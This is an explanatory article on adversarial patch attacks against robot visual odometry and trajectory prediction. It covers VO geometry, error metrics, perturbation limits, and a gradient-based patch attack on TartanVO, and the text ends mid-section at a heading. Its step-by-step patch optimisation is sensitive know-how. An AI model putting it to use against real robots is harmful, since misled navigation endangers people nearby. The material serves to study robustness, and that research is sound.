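# Adversarial patch attacks on visual odometry and trajectory prediction in robot navigation

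## What visual odometry and trajectory prediction compute

Visual odometry (VO) estimates a camera's motion from the images it takes. A program compares each image with the next, works out how the camera turned and moved in between, and combines these motions into a path. Drones, cars and headsets use VO, especially where satellite positioning is poor. According to *Tutorial*, a survey article on VO listed by Graz University of Technology, Nister coined the term in 2004 by analogy with wheel odometry, which measures a vehicle's motion by counting wheel turns.

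A trajectory prediction model uses the recent positions of pedestrians or cars around the robot to forecast how they will move over the next few seconds.

Both tasks now rely heavily on neural networks, and it is well documented that small, deliberately chosen changes to a network's input can greatly alter its output. An adversarial patch is one such change: a picture, occupying one region of the scene, that an attacker optimises until the model errs. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) claim to be the first to show that a patch placed in the scene can significantly increase a VO model's error.

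### Three meanings of "trajectory"

The robotics literature uses one word for three different objects:

- The **estimated path** is the robot's record of where it has been. VO produces it, and it concerns the robot's own past.
- The **forecast** is a guess at where other agents will go. Its input is usually a list of coordinates. A common set-up for pedestrians supplies eight past positions, 0.4 seconds apart, and asks for the next twelve.
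- The **planned trajectory** is the path that the robot's own planner or policy proposes to follow. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, study navigation models that take recent camera images plus a photograph of the goal, and output either a single next waypoint or a series of them.

A planner may use both the robot's estimated position and the forecasts of others' movement, so an error in either can carry into the plan. The errors cause different failures. If the estimated path is wrong, the robot chooses actions suited to the wrong location. If a forecast is wrong, it can misjudge a gap in traffic. If the plan is wrong, it can hit a wall even if its position estimate is correct.

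The inputs also differ, which affects how a patch can attack each system. A patch changes pixels, which a forecaster that takes only coordinates never receives. The patch could affect such a forecaster only through the detector and tracker that supply the coordinates. Results for one kind of trajectory are therefore weak evidence about another.

### From pairs of images to a path

In its simplest form, a VO model takes two consecutive images and returns a rotation $R_t$, which describes how the camera turned, and a translation $q_t$, which describes how far it moved along each of three axes. Nemcovsky and colleagues follow the usual practice and put both into one 4×4 matrix:

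$$\delta_t=\begin{pmatrix}R_t & q_t\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row carries no information about the motion. It makes the arithmetic work, so that multiplying two such matrices gives the combined motion:

$$\delta_0\,\delta_1=\begin{pmatrix}R_0R_1 & q_0+R_0q_1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

A path of $L$ steps is the product of all $L$ matrices. The top right entry of the product shows why the estimate drifts, or gradually departs from the truth. The rotation $R_0$ turns the next translation $q_1$ before it is added to $q_0$, so an error in $R_0$ changes the direction of all later motion, while an error in $q_0$ shifts later positions by a constant amount.

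Suppose a model's estimate of one turn is off by 2 degrees and everything else is right. After another 10 m, the estimated position is 10 × sin 2° ≈ 0.35 m from the true one, and after 100 m it is about 3.5 m away. If a steady bias instead adds the 2 degrees evenly over 10 m and continues at the same rate, the sideways error is only about 0.17 m at 10 m, but it grows with the square of the distance. At 20 m it equals the error from the single bad turn, 0.70 m, and beyond that it is larger. Errors of random sign partly cancel, but a patch that stays in view over many frames can bias the estimate the same way in each of them, which makes it potentially more harmful than noise of the same size.

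Even good visual odometry systems drift without an attacker. *Stereo Visual Odometry with In-the-Loop Geometric Feed-Forward Models Towards Dense Metric Mapping* (Maken, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which ORB-SLAM3, a widely used classical system, had an error of 0.15 m over 5 m stretches of one driving recording and 2.69 m over 100 m stretches, or roughly 3% of the distance in both cases. Learned motion estimates can drift too. *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual Inertial Estimation?* (2026) describes a test on driving data in which a network called MonoViT captured the motion from frame to frame, but the accumulated path drifted so badly that the study recommends the network only as one input to a larger estimator. *Scale-Consistent Monocular Fisheye Visual Odometry via Spherical Bundle Adjustment-Guided Unsupervised Depth Learning* (2026) reports that OV2SLAM, another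 classical system, never lost track in its tests but still had an average position error of about 335 m.

One difficulty with a single camera is scale, because a short move past nearby objects can produce the same pair of images as a long move past distant ones. A monocular (single-camera) system can therefore recover the direction of a step from the images' geometry, but it needs another source for the length, such as learned expectations about the size of objects or a speed sensor. Two cameras a known distance apart remove the ambiguity, which is why Maken and colleagues use a stereo pair.

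### SLAM and place recognition

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) starts from the same kind of step-by-step estimate and adds a lasting map and *loop closure*. When the robot returns to a spot it has already mapped, the system matches the new view to the old one to measure the robot's current position and orientation relative to its earlier ones. It then adjusts the estimated path in between to fit that measurement. This removes much of the drift that built up around the loop, but a robot on a one-way trip gets no such correction.

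Teed, Lipson and Deng (2022), in *Deep Patch Visual Odometry*, treat VO as SLAM with loop closure disabled, and Hilscher, de Mayo and colleagues (2026), in *VOCA*, distinguish the two in much the same way. Loop closure is a more useful test than whether a system has a map, because many VO systems also keep a small local map. Hilscher and colleagues point out that MoV-SLAM has no loop closure despite its name, and they switch off loop closure in ORB-SLAM3 to compare its tracking with that of pure VO systems.

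Visual place recognition finds which stored image the current view most resembles. It identifies a place but doesn't estimate how the camera got there. SLAM systems use it to find candidate loops. ORB-SLAM3, for example, uses a "bag of words", a tally of the visual features in each image. Some robots navigate by place recognition more directly. In experiments by Guerrier and colleagues, each robot had a chain of photographs from an earlier run, and the model repeatedly estimated which photograph was nearest. The models often confused places that looked alike. Such errors make the estimated location jump suddenly to the wrong place, whereas VO estimates drift gradually.

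### Learned systems in 2026

DROID-SLAM and Deep Patch Visual Odometry (DPVO) combine a neural network with a geometric optimiser. The network estimates how points move from image to image, and the optimiser searches for the camera positions and depths that best fit those movements, a step called bundle adjustment. DUSt3R, MASt3R and VGGT are larger feed-forward models, which predict the 3D structure of a scene directly from two or more images. MASt3R-SLAM and VGGT-SLAM 2.0 are full SLAM systems built around such models.

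The feed-forward models need a lot of computation and memory, which *Keyframe-Based Feed-Forward Visual Odometry* (2026) describes as a severe restriction on long sequences. Hilscher and colleagues consider the models not yet viable on constrained hardware. The models also have to process long videos in chunks, and *HyVGGT-VO* (2026) notes that keeping the scale consistent from chunk to chunk remains hard. One response is a hybrid like that of Maken and colleagues, which uses classical stereo VO for frame-by-frame tracking and runs a feed-forward model, MapAnything, only at selected frames. A small robot in 2026 may well run classical or hybrid software, but published benchmarks don't show what commercial robots actually use.

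*Robust Visual SLAM for UAV Navigation in GPS-Denied and Degraded Environments* (Kumar, Deepak and Kumar, 2026) compared five systems on recordings that included dim, hazy and blurred scenes. Under those conditions, MASt3R was more accurate than ORB-SLAM3, with an average error of 0.027 m against 0.156 m, but slower, at 5.8 frames per second against 28.3. The ranking deserves some caution because Kumar and colleagues picked the sequences by hand and reported a lower error for DPVO than Teed and colleagues did. On six recordings from EuRoC, a drone dataset, Kumar and colleagues give DPVO an error of 0.038 m, while the results published by Teed and colleagues average 0.099 m, with none below 0.049 m.

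Over all eleven EuRoC recordings, Teed and colleagues report errors of 0.105 m for DPVO and 0.680 m for TartanVO, the older model that Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked. The best-studied target of patch attacks is therefore noticeably less accurate than current systems on clean images, but this doesn't show whether it is also easier to attack.

In Deep Patch Visual Odometry (DPVO), a "patch" is a small square region of a video frame that the network tracks through neighbouring frames, not an adversarial patch. DPVO samples these patches at random positions, 96 per frame by default. Teed and colleagues also use "trajectory" for the positions of one patch across frames, which is a fourth sense of the word in addition to the three above.

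### How researchers measure the error

**Relative pose error** (RPE) measures local accuracy. The evaluator takes two moments a fixed interval $\Delta$ apart, computes the true and the estimated motion between them, and compares the two. With $T_i$ for the estimated pose (position and orientation) at moment $i$, $\tilde T_i$ for the true one, and $\mathrm{tr}(\cdot)$ for the translation part of a motion, the usual translation score over $M$ intervals is

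$$\mathrm{RPE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\left\|\mathrm{tr}\!\left(T_i^{-1}T_{i+\Delta}\right)-\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\tilde T_i^{-1}\tilde T_{i+\Delta}\right)\right\|^2}$$

The interval matters a great deal, and it differs between papers. Hilscher and colleagues, who call the measure relative trajectory error, use six frames. Maken and colleagues use distances from 5 to 100 m. *ZeroVO* (2025) averages over stretches of 100 to 800 m and reports the drift per 100 m.

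**Absolute trajectory error** (ATE) measures the whole path at once. The evaluator first shifts and rotates the estimated path as a rigid body to fit the true one as closely as possible, then takes the root mean square of the remaining distances. In the notation of *The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2018), with $p_i$ for estimated and $\hat p_i$ for true positions at $N$ moments,

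$$\mathrm{ATE}=\min_{T}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left\|T p_i-\hat p_i\right\|^2}$$

The two measures can give sharply different results. In tests by Hilscher and colleagues on heavily compressed video from a room, ORB-SLAM3 had one of the best average ATEs, about 9 cm, but exceeded their 10 cm limit on relative error in every sequence because its path jittered. ATE is also sensitive to outliers, so a few bad frames can dominate the score. This is the main criticism in *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?* (2022).

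The alignment step is the bigger problem for judging an attack. If the same 2-degree error occurs at the very start of the path, the estimate is the true path rotated by 2 degrees. Alignment rotates it back, so the ATE is zero, although a robot relying on the estimate would be 0.35 m off after 10 m. Kumar and colleagues also allow the alignment to rescale the path, which is common for single cameras but hides a constant error in scale. Nemcovsky and colleagues avoid this by not aligning the paths. They start both from the same pose and measure the distance between their end points.

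Studies also differ in how they count runs in which the system loses track. *OpenVIO* (2026), which presents a system combining cameras with motion sensors and compares it with nine others, counts a failed run as an infinite error and reports medians. Kumar and colleagues average the error over valid trajectories and report the tracking success rate separately. An attack that made a system lose track altogether could leave such an average almost unchanged.

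Trajectory forecasts are scored with simpler metrics. **Average displacement error** (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and actual positions over all forecast steps, and **final displacement error** (FDE) is the distance at the last step. If the error in a twelve-step forecast starts at 0.1 m and grows by 0.1 m per step, the ADE is 0.65 m and the FDE is 1.2 m. Many models output several possible trajectories, and evaluators often score only the one closest to the actual path, so a model can score well even when some of its other trajectories are very wrong.

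### Gradients, access and the loop

A gradient lists how much a quantity changes for a small change in each number it depends on. A network's output depends on its weights and its input. Training computes the gradient of the error with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the error, while the images stay fixed. An attack leaves the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixel values to change the pixels so that the error increases.

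A colour image of 640 × 448 pixels, the size that Nemcovsky and colleagues use, contains 860,160 such values, and one backward pass through the network computes all their slopes. Changing a single value has little effect, but the effects of many changes add up. If 10,000 values each have a slope of 0.001 m per unit of brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1), and each moves by 0.05 in the harmful direction, the predicted increase in error is half a metre. The prediction holds only for small changes, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the slopes each time. Matrix multiplication is also differentiable, so an attacker can trace the slope of the final position error back through the whole chain of motions to the pixels of every frame.

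An attacker with **white-box** access has the model's structure and weights and can compute these gradients exactly. An attacker with **black-box** access cannot see the model's internals, and usually either estimates the gradients from its outputs on many queries or optimises against a different model and hopes that the result carries over. Access to the model is separate from access to the camera feed. Nemcovsky and colleagues use the VO model's gradients, so their attack is white-box, but the patch hangs in the scene and the attacker never alters the images inside the robot.

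In an **open-loop** test the images are fixed in advance, so the model's errors on one frame don't change the next. Kumar and colleagues compared systems this way, running each one on recordings. In a **closed-loop** test the model's output steers the robot and so determines what the camera records next. Guerrier and colleagues tested five navigation models this way, without an attacker, on a tracked vehicle and a four-legged robot. Nemcovsky and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in simulation, in which a simple path follower uses the VO estimate as the drone's current position and computes the next motion towards a target.

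In closed-loop control, the robot's response to an error can make it worse or better. If VO wrongly estimates a 2-degree turn to the left, a controller that relies on that estimate will turn the robot 2 degrees to the right, taking it off its route. The robot's new viewpoint may also put the patch out of view or bring it closer.

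## What makes a patch a bounded perturbation

An attack reveals little about a model unless the attacker's changes are limited. An attacker who could replace every pixel could feed a drone footage of a different street, and a VO model would then get the drone's motion wrong even if it correctly estimated the motion in the footage. Researchers therefore fix in advance which changes an attacker may make. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) defines a set $\mathcal T$ of allowed perturbations. The attacker may pick any $\delta$ from $\mathcal T$, provided that the changed picture $x+\delta$ is still a valid image.

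### Limits on size, number and place

The usual limits are norms, which measure the size of a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define three of them for images whose values run from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

A limit of $\epsilon$ on the $\ell_\infty$ distance lets the attacker change every pixel, but no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The $\ell_0$ distance is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. The $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, measures the overall size of the change.

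Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes, while other researchers count each colour value separately. Croce and colleagues warn that a limit on changed pixels isn't directly comparable to a limit on changed colour values. Their attack raised the error of VGG, an image classifier, to 98.2% with 50 changed pixels and to 92.8% with 50 changed colour values.

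A patch confines the change to one region and replaces what was there. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, express this with a mask $m$ that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside. With $P$ for the patch and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication,

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot P$$

A patch can change a pixel inside its region from black to white, but it changes nothing outside that region. The table compares three changes to a colour image of 640 × 448 pixels. The patch in the last row covers 22.2% of the image, which is the average coverage of the largest patch that Nemcovsky and colleagues tested.

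| Change | Pixels changed ($\ell_0$) | Largest change ($\ell_\infty$) | Overall amount ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 0.03 | 286,720 | 0.03 | 27.8 |
| 50 pixels go from black to white | 50 | 1 | 12.2 |
| Every value in the patch shifts by 0.3 | about 63,650 | 0.3 | 131 |

The order of the rows depends on the column, so attacks can't be ranked by success rates measured under different limits. An attack on a forecaster that takes coordinates as input needs a different kind of limit, one on how far it may shift the past positions.

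Any patch of $k$ pixels also satisfies an $\ell_0$ limit of $k$, so in principle an attacker who may place the $k$ pixels anywhere can do at least as much harm. But the best placement is difficult to find, because each pixel is either changed or not, and gradients handle such choices badly. In the 50-pixel test on VGG, a version of projected gradient descent with full access to the model reached 87.0%, while the random search of Croce and colleagues, which uses no gradients, reached the 98.2% given above. Once the region is fixed, the attacker only has to choose the colours, and gradients work much better for that.

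### From universal noise to a printed sticker

Early attacks computed a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single noise pattern $v$ that would change the label of almost any image it was added to. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current $v$ fails to change an image's label, it adds to $v$ the smallest extra change that does, then projects the result back inside the norm limit.

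In one series of tests, the noise could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. People could barely see it, but when it was added to 50,000 images that had not been used to compute it, it changed the labels that the VGG-F network assigned to 93.7% of them and ResNet-152 to 84.0%. Because the noise covers the whole picture, an attacker would normally need access to the camera feed to add it.

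In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the small limit on how much each pixel could change and altered only part of the image. They optimised one patch over many images, with random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in new scenes. VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence once they placed the patch, printed as a sticker, beside the banana. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was much less effective.

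Brown and colleagues cite an earlier localised attack that used adversarial spectacle frames, but the frames were made for one wearer's face, whereas the sticker didn't depend on the scene. LaVAN, a patch attack from about the same time, was confined to the digital domain, according to *PatchCleanser* (2021).

Brown and colleagues also tried a disguised patch, which had to stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of an innocent-looking picture. That limit is optional, and Nemcovsky and colleagues don't use it.

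### How the patch enters a frame

Because VO works on successive frames, the same patch has to appear in all of them, each time as the camera would see it from its current position. Nemcovsky and colleagues compute each attacked frame as

$$I_P=H(P)*(I_1-I_0)+I_0$$

Here $P$ is the patch, with values from 0 to 1, and $H(P)$ is the patch after a geometric transformation places it in the frame. $I_0$ is the frame with the patch area black, and $I_1$ is the same frame with the area white. The asterisk means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Outside the patch area, $I_0$ and $I_1$ are identical, so their difference is zero and the frame is unchanged there.

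If a pixel has $I_0=0.1$ and $I_1=0.7$, and the patch has the value 0.5 there, the camera records $0.5\times(0.7-0.1)+0.1=0.4$. Black paint still reflects some light, so the pixel can't go below 0.1, or above 0.7 even with white paint. If the same spot falls into shade, with $I_0=0.05$ and $I_1=0.25$, the camera records 0.15 and the attacker's range shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2.

Nemcovsky and colleagues call $I_0$ and $I_1$ albedo images, after the term for the share of light that a surface reflects. These images set the limits on brightness. During optimisation the program keeps every patch value between 0 and 1, and the formula maps that interval to the range that the material and lighting permit. A separate $\epsilon$ would add a restriction with no physical basis. In the worked example the pixel can lie anywhere within 0.3 of 0.4, which amounts to an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 around mid-grey,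 more than seven times the limit for the universal noise. This limit varies from pixel to pixel and from frame to frame.

The size of the board sets the other limit, on area, and smaller boards did less harm. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) likewise limits both the number of pixels and the change to each value, but it does so to keep the changes hard to see. In the general definition in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the limit also usually serves to keep a perturbation invisible. The formula of Nemcovsky and colleagues bounds the patch but does not make it inconspicuous. Their simulated patch is a 30 m square on the side of a building.

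The formula also removes the need to render the scene again for each new version of the patch. Nemcovsky and colleagues used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to produce $I_0$, $I_1$ and the geometry of every frame in advance. Their optimiser could then insert each version with one multiplication and one addition.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that the recorded value rises in a straight line from black to white. Many cameras store brightness on a curved scale, so mid-tones may be slightly off. The formula also leaves out light that the patch casts onto its surroundings.

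The "clean" scene in these experiments, $I_0$, already contains a large black board, so the reported increases in error are relative to a scene with that board, not one with a bare wall.

### Why the same patch looks different in every frame

The transformation $H$ is a homography, which maps a flat surface to its image in a camera. It multiplies a point $(u,v)$ on the patch, written as $(u,v,1)$, by a 3×3 matrix to get three numbers $(a,b,c)$. The point then appears in the frame at $(a/c,\,b/c)$. The division produces perspective, making the far edge of the patch look shorter than the near one. Four known points on the patch determine the matrix if no three lie on one line.

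A fixed limit in metres on the wall becomes a different number of pixels in each frame as the camera moves. The simulated camera has a field of view of 80 degrees across 640 pixels, so a 30 m board straight ahead and 50 m away is about 229 pixels wide and fills 18% of the picture. After the camera has flown 10 m towards it, the board is 286 pixels wide and fills 29%. These percentages are close to the range of 18.1% to 27.3% that Nemcovsky and colleagues report.

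If an attacker adds the same universal noise $v$ to every frame of a video, the noise stays at the same pixels while the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a lens. The patch moves with the wall, so over those 10 m its left and right edges each travel about 29 pixels outwards, as the edges of any flat object in that place would.

The patch's movement in the image is therefore accurate evidence of the camera's motion, and a perfect VO system could use it to estimate that motion correctly. The error must come from how the network processes the pattern, perhaps because it matches a detail in one frame to the wrong detail in the next.

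### Cases that test the definition

A random texture can meet every limit above, but its pattern isn't designed to cause errors. Nemcovsky and colleagues use random patches and pixel-shuffled copies of their best universal patch as controls. Both gave slightly smaller errors than the black board. The universal patch roughly tripled the error on the trajectories used to optimise it.

Shuffling a patch keeps its colours but destroys their arrangement, so the comparison with the shuffled patch shows that the arrangement matters. Shuffling also removes every large shape, so an ordinary advertisement would have been a stricter control, closer to the toaster picture that Brown and colleagues used.

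A pattern is adversarial if someone searched for a harmful one, and the search doesn't need gradients. Croce and colleagues try random changes and keep those that help the attack. An attacker can also search for the patch's position instead of its picture. Nemcovsky and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ikram and others in which a simple, highly textured patch at selected spots produced false loop closures in SLAM. This attack makes a bounded change to the scene, although the picture was not optimised.

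A patch whose content moves, such as a video on a screen, can obey the same limits on area and brightness in every frame and still give the attacker much more freedom. Over 60 frames, the attacker can choose up to 60 pictures instead of one. The video can also show motion that contradicts the camera's own, which a fixed board can't do. And because a screen emits light, the scene's lighting no longer limits its brightness. Results for moving patches therefore apply to a larger set $\mathcal T$ and are weak evidence of how harmful a fixed board is.

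**A static patch with a switch** is the subject of Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*. Their printed patch is meant to have no effect until coloured light falls on it or a particular object, such as a traffic cone, stands nearby. If $c_k$ is the $k$-th lighting condition and $y_k$ the wrong output wanted under it, the patch has to satisfy

$$f(x+\delta)=y,\qquad f(x+\delta+c_k)=y_k,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

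where $y$ is the correct output. The norm limit covers the printed change $\delta$ but not the light $c_k$, so the total change to the picture can exceed $\epsilon$. In the terms of the insertion formula, $P$ stays fixed while the coloured light changes $I_0$ and $I_1$. The patch is still a bounded perturbation. The whole attack is bounded only if the lighting has a stated limit as well.

Each extra condition leaves fewer patches that satisfy all of them. For ResNet-50 on traffic signs, Jiang and colleagues report 74.9% correct answers without coloured light, and success rates of 87.3% for one wrong answer under one light and 99.7% for another under a second light. All the conditions held together in 65.4% of cases. When the trigger was an object, its position affected the result. In physical tests with a stop sign and a cone as the trigger, the success rate with the cone present fell from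 95.5% to 51.5% as the cone moved away from the sign. Jiang and colleagues tested classification, object detection, depth estimation and segmentation (labelling each pixel by what it shows), but not visual odometry.

**Fog and rain** appear in Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, a test framework that calls them "perturbations" and "adversarial conditions". Its fog formula looks a little like the patch formula:

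$$I_{\text{fog}}=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d},\qquad \beta=\frac{3.912}{V}$$

$J$ is the clear image, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $V$ the visibility in metres. At a visibility of 50 m, an object 5 m away keeps 68% of its contrast, one at 25 m keeps 14%, and one at 50 m keeps 2%. In uniform fog, $V$ alone sets the density everywhere. Fog can change the image far more than any patch does, but it involves no designed pattern.

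The framework does include a search for the visibility at which a system starts to fail. Hefny and colleagues find it by repeatedly halving a range of visibilities, and in their tests they count an absolute trajectory error above 1.5 m as failure. For ORB-SLAM3 on a driving sequence converted to a foggy night, the error was 0.304 m at a visibility of 24 m and 28.255 m at 21 m.

This search is for the mildest fog that breaks the system, whereas a patch attack is a search for the most harmful picture within a fixed limit. A system can do well on one test and badly on the other. "Adverse" would be a better word than "adversarial" for the weather.

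### What "physical" means here

Researchers use "physical" in two senses. Sharma and colleagues use it for attacks that someone prints and brings into the real world, while Guo and colleagues use it for attacks that still work when a camera captures them. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes many tests in which researchers print a patch, attach it to an object and photograph or film it. Brown and colleagues tested patches this way, as did Jiang and colleagues with a camera on a ground vehicle.

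Nemcovsky and colleagues use the word "physical" in their title, but neither their paper nor its supplement reports printing an optimised patch and filming it. To collect real data, they flew a small drone, a DJI Tello, in an indoor arena while a motion capture system recorded its true path. A flat screen at the edge of the arena carried four Aruco markers, printed black-and-white squares that software can locate easily. The researchers used the markers to locate the patch area in each frame, and used their black and white parts to estimate how dark and how bright a print on the same material would look. They adjusted that estimate for uneven lighting, using the lightness of the original frame, and then inserted the patch digitally.

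The camera motion, background and sensor noise in those frames are real, but the patch is a prediction of what the camera would have recorded. The insertion formula has no term for colours a printer can't reproduce, glare, blur on the patch as the drone moves, or automatic exposure reacting to a bright board.

Such losses can weaken an attack. Brown and colleagues found that their printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture, and they suggest that the lack of optimisation for printing may be one reason. Digital compositing skips the printing step, so it probably makes an attack look stronger than it would be in print. The odometry patch has not been tested in print, so the size of this difference is unknown.

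In the closed-loop test by Nemcovsky and colleagues, Blender renders the finished patch as part of the scene at every step, without compositing. This keeps the light and geometry consistent, but the whole world is simulated. Their conclusion that such patches "could be used to harm systems in both simulated and real-world scenes" is therefore well supported for simulation, but for real scenes it rests on real footage in which the patch's appearance was calculated.

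## How a patch is optimised against visual odometry

Nemcovsky and colleagues searched for harmful patches by following the gradients of a single VO model, TartanVO. The effect a patch can have on TartanVO depends on how the model estimates motion from images.

### TartanVO

*TartanVO* (Wang, Hu and Scherer, 2020) estimates camera motion with two networks. The first, an existing network called PWC-Net, estimates optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each point in the picture has moved between two consecutive images. For images of 640 × 448 pixels, it returns a grid of 160 × 112 flow vectors. The second, the pose network, is a modified version of the image-recognition network ResNet50. It turns that grid into three numbers for the camera's translation and three for its rotation. The pose network also receives a map computed from the camera's focal length and image centre, because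 the same motion shifts the picture further when the focal length is longer.

Classical VO also matches points and then computes the motion, but it usually discards matches that disagree with the majority. TartanVO has no separate step for this, so it can cope with a region of false flow only if its pose network learned to do so in training.

The training data came from TartanAir, a collection of more than 400,000 simulated frames. Wang and colleagues first trained the pose network on the true flow and then trained both networks together. With $F$ for the flow, $q$ for the translation, $R$ for the rotation, hats for the model's estimates and $\lambda$ for a weight, the training loss for one pair of images is

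$$L=\lambda\,\|\hat F-F\|+\left\|\frac{\hat q}{\|\hat q\|}-\frac{q}{\|q\|}\right\|+\|\hat R-R\|$$

The middle term divides each translation by its own length, so it compares only direction. If the camera moved 0.17 m forward and the model returns 2 m forward, that term is zero. Wang and colleagues chose this form because a single camera can't measure the length of a step. The length of the raw output is therefore not meaningful, and the user has to supply the real one. In the published code, castacks' *TartanVO*, the test script reads a file of camera poses to set the scale, and uses 1.0 if there is no file.

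Wang and colleagues tested the model on KITTI, a set of driving recordings not used in its training, after aligning the translations with the true ones. The model's estimated position drifted by an average of 5.48% over stretches of 100 to 800 m. ORB-SLAM drifted by 12.16%, but its rotation error was 0.30 degrees per 100 m, compared with 3.05 for the model.

### Why a small flow error is enough

On its own, PWC-Net had held up well against small patches. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) optimised patches covering 0.1% to 4.8% of the image against five optical flow networks. The patches raised the average error of FlowNetC, an older network, by 100% to 555%, but raised PWC-Net's by only 3% to 13%. PWC-Net's added errors also stayed within the area covered by the patch.

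Nemcovsky and colleagues use a larger patch, and their simulated drone moves only about 0.17 m between frames. A sideways step of that length shifts a point 50 m away by about 1.3 pixels in the image. A forward step shifts points at the same distance outwards by about 1.1 pixels at the left and right edges, and by less nearer the centre. A flow error of about one pixel can therefore make it hard to tell flying forward from flying sideways.

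The largest patch tested by Ranjan and colleagues raised PWC-Net's average error from 11.03 to 12.52 pixels. This 1.49-pixel increase is small relative to the original error, but it suggests how a flow network can look robust on its own benchmark and still mislead a pose network that relies on fractions of a pixel. The comparison with TartanVO is loose, because the driving scenes in the PWC-Net test contain much larger motions and TartanVO can also use nearer objects, which shift further.

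*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021), which concentrates on FlowNetC, traces successful patch attacks to the aperture problem. A long straight edge seen through a small window looks the same after it slides along its own length, so nobody can measure its motion in that direction. Repeated patterns are similarly ambiguous because one stripe can match the next. The odometry patches may work the same way, but Nemcovsky and colleagues report the error in the path and don't report the error in the flow, so their results don't show which of the two networks fails.

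### The flights

The study uses two sets of short flights, each a sequence of frames with the drone's true motion.

| | Rendered | Indoor |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 100 | 48 |
| Frames per flight | 60 | 45 |
| Speed | 5 m/s | about 1 m/s |
| Length | nearly 10 m | 1.56 m on average |
| Distance from the patch at the start | about 50 m | 7.2 m |
| Size of the patch | 30 × 30 m | 1.92 × 1.24 m |
| Average share of the picture | 22.2% | 8.8% |

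In the rendered set, ten flights start from each of ten points on a ring facing the patch. The camera turns slowly at a constant rate, typically by a few degrees per flight. In the indoor set, the drone flew roughly straight towards various points on the plane of the patch, and the researchers discarded flights with gaps in the camera's pose or the patch's coordinates. The flights within each set are similar, which makes it easier for one patch to work on all of them.

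The indoor figures don't quite agree. With the stated 82.6-degree field of view, a board of that size would fill about 2% of the picture from 7.2 m away, and it would have to be about 3.5 m away to fill 8.8%. The researchers may have cropped the frames.

### One run of the attack

The search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it on image classifiers and conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do significantly better. The name is confusing because the attack climbs. It descends on the negative of the loss, which amounts to increasing the loss. In the supplement to their paper, Nemcovsky and colleagues set out a version for a single flight:

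1. Give every value in the patch a random starting level between 0 and 1.
2. Insert the patch into every frame of the flight.
3. Run TartanVO on each pair of consecutive frames, with the true length of each step supplied.
4. Multiply the estimated motions together to get a path.
5. Compute the optimisation loss, which adds up position errors over many stretches of the path.
6. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the path, both networks and the insertion formula to the patch.
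7. Move every patch value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
8. Reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

The program repeats steps 2 to 8 a hundred times and returns the best patch it has found. With $\ell$ for the optimisation loss, steps 7 and 8 together are

$$P\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(P+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_P\,\ell),\,0,\,1\big)$$

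The same patch appears in all 60 frames, so its gradient is the sum of its effects in every frame. Brightening one spot may increase the error in some frames and reduce it in others, and the update follows the total. Frames where the patch is in shade contribute less because the insertion formula allows a smaller range of brightness there, which shrinks the gradient in proportion. Errors early in the flight tend to matter more, since a false rotation there rotates all the estimated motion that follows.

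Supplying the true step length in step 3 also changes the gradient. If the true length is $s$ and the program rescales the estimate to $s\,\hat q/\|\hat q\|$, the derivative of the result with respect to $\hat q$ is

$$\frac{s}{\|\hat q\|}\left(\mathrm{Id}-\frac{\hat q\,\hat q^{\top}}{\|\hat q\|^2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. The bracket removes any change along $\hat q$ itself. The optimiser gets no reward for making TartanVO overestimate a step and can only turn it.

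Step 7 uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value with almost no influence moves as far as one with a lot. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the step size $\alpha$, which limits how far any value can move in a run to $100\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were smaller than 0.01, a black pixel could never become white.

A search that starts at random might get stuck on a poor patch. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD for this problem by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. But their attacks made small changes to single images, and a product of 59 estimated motions may behave differently. The algorithm in the supplement runs once, without restarts, so a better search might find a more harmful patch.

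### One update, for one flight and for two

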